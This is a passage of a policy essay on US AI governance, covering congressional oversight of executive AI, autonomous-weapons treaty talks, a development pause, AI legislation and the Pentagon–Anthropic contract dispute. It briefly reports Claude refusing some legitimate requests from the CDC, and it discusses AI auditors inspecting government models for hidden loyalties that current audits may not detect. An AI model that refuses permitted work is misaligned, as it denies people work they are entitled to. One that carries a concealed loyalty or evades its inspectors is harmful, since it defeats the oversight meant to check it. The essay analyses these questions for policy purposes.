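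Other proposals would help outsiders notice abuse. Agencies would have to keep logs of what their AI did, and software would flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security agencies could take their concerns to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine secret systems. Forethought also suggests training government AI to follow the law or, at a minimum, never to help overthrow the constitutional order.

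Fisher goes further and would give Congress AI as strong as the president's, with as much total computing power. Automated inspectors that answer to Congress would read the inputs, outputs and written reasoning of every AI system in the executive branch. Congress created human inspectors general in 1978, but it placed them inside the agencies they watch. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

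Under his plan, if they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing power. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't let Congress overrule the executive by a vote of one chamber. Congress has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. It could get around this by funding the computing power for only a few months at a time, so the president would need its consent to continue. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time for a similar reason. But Congress often misses budget deadlines, and a quarrel over taxes could then shut down AI systems that the country needed for its defense.

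Congress would also need to trust the AIs that do the inspecting, because a company could hide a loyalty in them as easily as in the AIs they inspect. Fisher wants people to audit the first of these systems while humans still build them, and then to use each trusted system to check the next. Several AIs from different companies would check one another in case one had been compromised. To protect trade secrets, an AI auditor that found nothing wrong would keep no memory of the inspection. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has shown that an audit can reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a frontier model.

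Ball said in 2025 that the military was adopting AI too slowly. He also complained that public records laws discourage officials from using it openly, so young staff members use their personal accounts instead. If he is right, Forethought's logging rule could lead some officials to use AI where it isn't logged. Forethought concedes that its rules may slow adoption and prefers those that slow it least, since safeguards are of little use to a democracy that loses to a foreign rival.

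Limits on the executive look partisan whenever one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, as will happen from January 2027. Forethought sees divided government as an opportunity, because the opposition has a reason to investigate. Trump's supporters may see the same investigations as an attempt to cripple him. Congress could reduce this suspicion by passing limits that take effect only after the next presidential election, since neither party would know yet whose president they would bind, but this would mean two more years without them.

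### A treaty that each country can veto

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons are already spreading and that their users often won't know exactly whom or what they will strike. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A treaty could also spare countries that would rather not have such weapons from building them just because they expect their rivals to.

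Opponents answer that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. They also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second in minutes. The United States under Trump prefers voluntary norms. Biden's administration also resisted a binding treaty and promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023. Presidents of both parties have opposed a remedy that about three-quarters of Republicans and Democrats supported in a survey.

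The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a draft treaty by 2028. During the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting an agreement or "open to" negotiating one, a weaker commitment.

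The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of talks from a treaty supporter's point of view. Delegates had already dropped a promise that the result would be binding. At around 2 a.m. on November 21, they were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

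Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and countries will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold thinks serious supporters must now look elsewhere.

In 1997 most countries agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines in a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban greatly reduced the use of mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could lose members for the same reason.

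A treaty under this convention would also fail to address one of Fisher's main fears. The convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A president who sent armed robots against demonstrators could argue that the treaty didn't apply.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released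 after the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent's version would be an important promise if both governments stood by it. But "involved" is as vague as "human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive, and neither term requires a person to approve each attack. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it appeared in writing. The 2026 statements show that both governments find it useful to endorse human control, but neither has accepted a definition or an inspection that would limit its weapons.

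### A pause

Some people want to stop building more powerful AI until they know how to control it. In October 2025, Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Ball thinks the pause movement may find its natural home on the populist right, which already distrusts large technology companies. Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause in June 2026, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the Trump administration found the idea unacceptable.

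Fisher notes that many supporters of a pause usually favor new technology. He takes them seriously but thinks China might not stop. He also expects a pause to become harder to enforce as computers get cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $31 million in ten years and $1 million in twenty. By then, small countries and even hobbyists might be able to build dangerous AI, and stopping them would require the government to monitor ordinary people's computers. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require uranium, which is scarce, while chips are made from sand.

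The sand matters less than Fisher suggests, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could watch those factories and the largest data centers for years before they had any reason to look at home computers. Fisher's calculation is a good argument against expecting a pause to last forever, but ten years would be long enough to set up much of the oversight he wants.

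A domestic pause would be more dangerous for democracy if it exempted the armed forces, and fear of China would create strong pressure to exempt them. Fisher warns that heavy regulation of private AI could push development into the military, where it would be secret. The public and Congress would then have only older models, while the president's continued to improve.

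## The legislative record: what both parties have passed and what has stalled

Legislators have to vote on a particular rule that a particular official will enforce, and many who agree about a danger part ways there. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, three political scientists emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 of them, in 44 states, replied. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), reported that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about AI's risks in general, but not about formal regulation, policing or weapons:

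| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 |
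| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 |

The parties differed most over autonomous weapons, which are close to the threat that Fisher thinks everyone agrees on. The Program for Public Consultation found a gap of only 2 points between Republican and Democratic voters on a treaty against such weapons. The wording probably explains part of the difference between these results, since a treaty would bind other countries too.

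Fewer than 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators. The sample was also too small to prove that the parties agree. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 9-point gap on privacy has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be as large as 26 points. The evidence of a gap is stronger for autonomous weapons, where the same calculation puts it at 19 points or more.

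### How a bill in Idaho became unanimous

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can divide the parties: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which interest groups take part and which policy area the bill seems to belong to.

Some courts use software to estimate how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. In 2019, Idaho state representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that such tools were free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could introduce racial bias. Another representative answered that the tools did not consider race. A defense lawyer called the danger "a theoretical potential problem" and said the bail system was already unfair to people without money.

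Chaney then changed his argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill look more like a check on government software than a dispute about crime. After the committee narrowly approved the bill, legislators dropped the requirement to prove fairness. They kept the requirement to make the tools' documents public, with no exception for trade secrets, and the bill passed unanimously.

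The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped write the law. These companies lose customers when courts release people without bail. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to, so an industry that wanted regulation could win their support. But the people who first raised concerns about racial bias got a law that let them inspect the software without requiring anyone to fix it. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreements may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees a first step and the other sees a way to avoid further steps.

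That seems to have happened in Illinois. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A year later, Colorado adopted a tougher rule, pausing new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, and it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and the police were divided.

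Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often the same conflicts stop a bill from passing. Many bills have failed in Congress since.

### A task force and what followed

In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force. At the end of the year, all 24 members signed its 253-page report, which made 85 recommendations. But recommendations don't allocate money or name the official who will enforce them, and by 2026 the task force's two leaders, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, were promoting different bills.

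That June, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS tried to sort the 535 members of Congress by their statements and bills on AI, and found enough material on 256. Among them, nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the view more common in the other party. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told her that much of the earlier bipartisanship "ground to a halt".

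Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". When she emailed members to check her labels, anxious Democratic staff objected to the word "critical", and she ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. That lowered the critical share of the 134 Democrats she had classified by about 9 percentage points. Her categories also mix opinions about the technology with opinions about regulating it. A member who sponsored safeguards usually counted as critical, and one who wanted faster permits for AI's power supply usually counted as positive, so some of the divide she found is the parties' old disagreement about regulation. Her database is decent evidence that legislators disagree about remedies, but not much evidence about whether they fear different harms.

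### Two lopsided votes

The Take It Down Act is the most prominent AI measure Congress has passed. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Cruz often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. The House passed the act 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

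Digital rights groups objected that people could use the removal rule against lawful speech, but few legislators voted against the law. Trump gave the groups some reason for concern when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire its commissioners at will.

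Six weeks after Trump signed the act, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from his tax and spending bill. Because of the filibuster, most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority if its provisions mainly concern money. Cruz therefore turned the House's outright ban into a condition on broadband funding, as Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* explains. The condition first applied to the program's $42 billion. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe a version that applied to $500 million in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

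Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated over a compromise, then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban. Blackburn said it would let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee had passed a law the year before to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

The result is better read as the work of a blocking coalition than as near-total agreement that states should regulate AI. Democrats wanted state regulation, some Republicans wanted to protect children or artists, and others disliked Washington overruling their governors, but they needed to agree only on leaving the law as it was. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to take it out. Within months, some Republicans tried to put a similar provision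 into the annual defense bill, as Trump had asked, and failed again.

### The order of December 2025

After failing twice to get a Republican-controlled Congress to block state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them on December 11. The order provided for lawsuits against states, threatened to withhold grants, and called for a national framework, which only Congress can enact. According to Reason, the order exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions cover much of what Republican legislators had wanted to protect.

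Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states and served wealthy companies at the expense of the populist voters Trump claims to represent. "Neutered" is too strong, because the order did not repeal any state laws. But a state that depends on federal broadband money may hesitate to pass a law that could cost it a grant, even if the law would survive a court challenge.

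Supporters of the ban on state AI laws have a reasonable point about federal authority, since a model sold in every state is interstate commerce. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted federal principles "to prevent balkanized rulemaking". This is a good argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for removing state laws before a federal law exists, which is what many opponents thought the ban would do.

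### Bills without a vote

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, but that hasn't been enough to pass it. According to Lieu, the bill would require the homeland security secretary to consult the director of national intelligence and the Commerce Department before acting against a model. In the Senate, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill.

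Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley describes the bill as putting "a little more process" around tests the administration already does informally. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warns that the bill could let the department nationalize a company's technology.

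The FRONTIER Act changed after Obernolte introduced it in July with five co-sponsors, including the Florida Republican Scott Franklin and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original bill would have required independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that this clause made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

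Trahan's revised version of the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and, at least for now, no longer carries Obernolte's name. Trahan says they are still talking. Preempting state laws had been part of what the bill offered Republicans and the industry, and Democrats saw little reason to keep offering it after they won both chambers in November.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

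| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow; developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models |

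The proposal with the most intrusive powers is the only one with a Republican sponsor. She is one member of the House, so her sponsorship is little evidence of what her party as a whole would support, but it does count against the idea that Republicans will only support weak bills.

Hashim criticizes the SAFE AI Act because most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, a long time in AI. If Congress passed the act in the summer of 2027, most of its powers would begin only weeks before the next president's term. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, so Trump's administration would be the first to hold that power.

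### Military AI in the defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators attach measures to it that would not get floor time on their own. The act for fiscal 2026 gave Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. LawAI, a legal research institute, also lists a provision on the policy for waiving the Pentagon's rules on these weapons. These gains were modest because Congress got no new say over how the weapons are used.

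In 2026 several Democratic senators sought further limits on military AI, partly because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* compares two of their bills. Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous weapons from killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the defense secretary could waive the rule in extraordinary circumstances. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require the secretary to ask Congress to approve fully autonomous weapons by joint resolution, though it would exempt systems used for defense. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, preferred Gillibrand's required vote to Slotkin's waiver because it would make Congress decide.

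The Senate Armed Services Committee, under a Republican majority, finished its version of the defense bill on June 10. Its text largely followed a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrowed from another by Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's bill would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it chose targets. The military would log failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

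Republicans put these rules in the base text, the draft a committee starts from. Slotkin took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, since controversial language doesn't usually make it into the base text. But the same text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open to argument. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check the weapons, but the administration was asking to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. The committee's summary lists permission for a new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command among its reforms.

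Putting the rules in statute would still bind later defense secretaries, and records of how a weapon chose its targets would help investigators after a mistake. Republicans accepted the rules, which limited the president little because most of them restated what his Pentagon already said it did, but they did not accept Gillibrand's requirement that he win a vote in Congress first.

The House Armed Services Committee split over limits on how a president may use the armed forces. In June it voted 31 to 25 against a Democratic proposal to deny money to the National Guard quick-reaction units for crowd control that Trump had ordered the previous August. Another Democratic proposal, to ban the use of force in Mexico without congressional approval, failed by the same margin, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*. All the committee's Republicans then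 supported the full bill, but only about half the Democrats did. The bill usually draws only one or two dissenters, according to *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate* (Mitchell and Timotija, 2026). Jacobs, who voted no, criticized the president's use of the military in a statement, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2026).

These votes weren't about AI. Supporters of the Guard units could argue that governors need help with riots and that a president must be able to act quickly. But a member who trusts Trump with human soldiers at a protest probably won't see a need for special limits on his use of robots there. An amendment more closely related to AI, by the California Democrat Sam Liccardo, would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply high-risk technology. It failed 16–25 along party lines,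 according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated defense bill for fiscal 2027. Negotiators had worked from the House's bill and the one the committee reported in June (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), and they can drop or weaken anything in a committee's version. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as the negotiated bill is titled, includes requirements for autonomy in uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defenses against small drones. Both chambers still had to pass it.

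### What the successes have in common

Measures that attract both parties tend to help people who can already describe their injury, and to add little to the power of an institution that one party distrusts. Some of the main cases are these:

| Measure | People who could complain of harm now | Effect on the federal executive's power | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | People in sexual images published without consent | A narrow job for an existing agency | Law; 409–2 in the House |
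| Ratepayer Protection Act | Households with rising electricity bills | None to speak of | Passed the House 417–3 |
| Ban on state AI laws | Companies facing many sets of rules | Control over states' broadband money | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Autonomous weapon rules | Civilians in war zones | Makes the Pentagon's own policy binding | Accepted in the Senate committee's version |
| Limit on the National Guard units | Protesters | A loss | Failed 25–31 in committee |
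| AI Kill Switch Act | Almost nobody yet | Power to shut down a model | No floor vote |

Victims help a bill because they can testify, as Elliston Berry could to senators, about harm that has already happened, whereas a future harm such as a robot coup has no witnesses. Yet the autonomous weapon rules got into the Senate committee's bill without a famous victim, and having a sympathetic victim doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had 12 Senate co-sponsors from both parties by early 2026. Reason gave it and two bills on AI imitations of real people the best chances of passing, but only one of the three, the DEFIANCE Act, had passed the Senate at the time. All three protect identifiable people, and two would put heavy duties on companies.

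A narrow rule also helps, but it may do very little, as with the Ratepayer Protection Act. Avoiding new discretion for officials seems to matter more than avoiding a new agency. Nobody objected to giving the Federal Trade Commission a defined task, but the Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of an existing department decide what counts as a catastrophic risk.

Who gains power seems to explain the record best. It explains why Republicans accepted Reed's rules but not Gillibrand's vote, and why preemption drove Democrats away from a safety bill they otherwise liked. But there are only a handful of cases, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few after seeing how they turned out. The three December proposals will be a better test, because each would give the Commerce Department a good deal of discretion.

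### Money in the midterms

Industry money may explain why popular bills stall. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its money came largely from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and it wants one light set of national rules. Public First, whose network has received money from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

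The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes it. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

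Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First is hardly neutral, and many Republicans lost that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

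Money can influence legislators even when it doesn't change who wins an election. A member who saw what Bores faced might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that decision would not appear in any spending record. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the sums "obviously" affect members of Congress, and fear of donors may be one reason Democratic staff disliked the label "critical". But others worry about losing to China or want the gains from AI. Money also cannot explain the 99–1 vote, in which the industry lost something it badly wanted.

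### The president and the calendar

Trump's opposition probably matters more. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That comes close to proposing what people who fear an unchecked executive are worried about. His defenders can answer that he was making a point about existing law, since he added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration also uses that power. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues note, although no bill requiring audits had passed.

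Republicans say they follow Trump's lead. Representative Vince Fong of California told NOTUS that "the president's leadership is critical", and Magaziner blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back. Yet Trump couldn't get a Republican Congress to override state laws. His record on AI suggests that, like most presidents, he can block a bill more easily than get one passed. This is particularly useful to him because he prefers the law as it is.

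The filibuster explains less than people often assume. The ban on state laws needed only a simple majority in the Senate and still failed. The eleven bills were waiting in the House, which has no filibuster, but they had no place on the schedule. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-regulate". John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to a short session full of other priorities. Senate Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15, Roll Call reported, although warnings from the industry had dominated the news for days. Their leader, John Thune, was still negotiating an AI bill with Klobuchar.

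From January, Democrats will set the schedule in Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already preparing bills for the new session. With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to overcome a filibuster of an AI bill and 13 to override a veto. To win those votes, they will have to offer Republicans something, most obviously preemption of state AI laws.

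### Why the states keep passing laws

Both parties have enacted AI laws in the states they run. In 2024, Tennessee's Republican legislature voted unanimously to protect performers' voices from AI imitation, and Utah required some businesses to disclose when a customer was talking to AI. In 2025, Texas banned building AI to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. The law's Republican sponsor had first proposed a much broader bill on high-risk uses but narrowed it after businesses objected, much as Chaney had in Idaho. Democratic California and New York went further in 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law came from Bores's bill.

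The passage of AI laws in both Republican and Democratic states is weaker evidence of bipartisan agreement than it seems. One party controls the governorship and the whole legislature in most states, so Texas Republicans and California Democrats can each regulate AI without the other party's votes. But one-party control may not be why the laws pass. Research that Jacobson and colleagues cite found that it did not explain which states adopted AI laws, and that economic conditions such as unemployment explained more.

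State legislatures also avoid some of the questions that stall legislation in Congress. They don't have to decide whether to override other states' laws or how to win a race with China. Enforcement usually falls to the state attorney general, and legislators often have a good sense of which party will hold that office. Texas has had a Republican attorney general since 1999, so a Republican legislator there can vote for an AI law with a fair idea of which party will enforce it. Members of Congress can't know which party will enforce a federal law after 2028.

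## A case: the Pentagon, Anthropic and limits on military AI

Congress has not decided whether an AI company may limit what the armed forces do with its models. Anthropic tried to bar the military by contract from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in 2026 its dispute with the Pentagon reached two federal courts. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides mainly disagreed about who had the authority to set such limits.

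### A contract with two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always included the two bans.

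That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a memo section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

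Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label typically reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the bans. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

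Amodei refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to switch. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Yet the next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

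### The case for "all lawful uses"

Americans can vote out the president and Congress if they dislike how the military behaves, but they can't vote out Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and that danger is real even if one trusts this particular company. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk, a private citizen, refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

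Contract terms also have to apply to situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a hundred drones attack a ship, and its crew can't approve each shot in time. Letting software choose the targets might count as lethal autonomous warfare, and the captain can't wait for lawyers to decide. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their bans, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for them. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer under fire it would feel like asking permission. If several suppliers each wrote their own bans, an officer might also need to know which company's model was running before giving an order.

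The Pentagon also worried about restrictions inside the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution, including respect for privacy and political freedom. No customer can predict every request such a model will refuse. In 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The episode shows that a company can block legitimate government work without meaning to, but it is weak evidence about military systems because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security users.

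The *Washington Examiner* column *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* compared Anthropic's bans to Boeing selling the F-18 with a list of targets the buyer can't bomb. The column called Amodei's fears ridiculous but accepted that a private company may choose its customers.

### The case for refusing a sale

The comparison with Boeing works better for surveillance than for weapons. Amodei mainly argued that Claude could not operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could be disastrous. He told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Boeing could similarly warn that a plane would break up above a certain speed without being accused of seizing control of the air force. Although the Pentagon could reply that it does its own testing and would not field a weapon that didn't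 work, Anthropic knows more about Claude than any customer does, and a supplier that doubts its product has good reason not to promise that it is fit for every lawful use.

Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not anticipate. For example, agencies can buy some phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. Where a few analysts could once examine a few people's records, a model could combine millions of people's records with their purchases and posts, and the agency might break no law. The promise to stay within the law would therefore offer little protection against the surveillance Anthropic feared.

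The company's case is weaker here in one respect, because it has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have, and in a democracy, Congress should change an outdated law. Anthropic could answer that it wasn't stopping Congress from doing that or the Pentagon from finding another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch.

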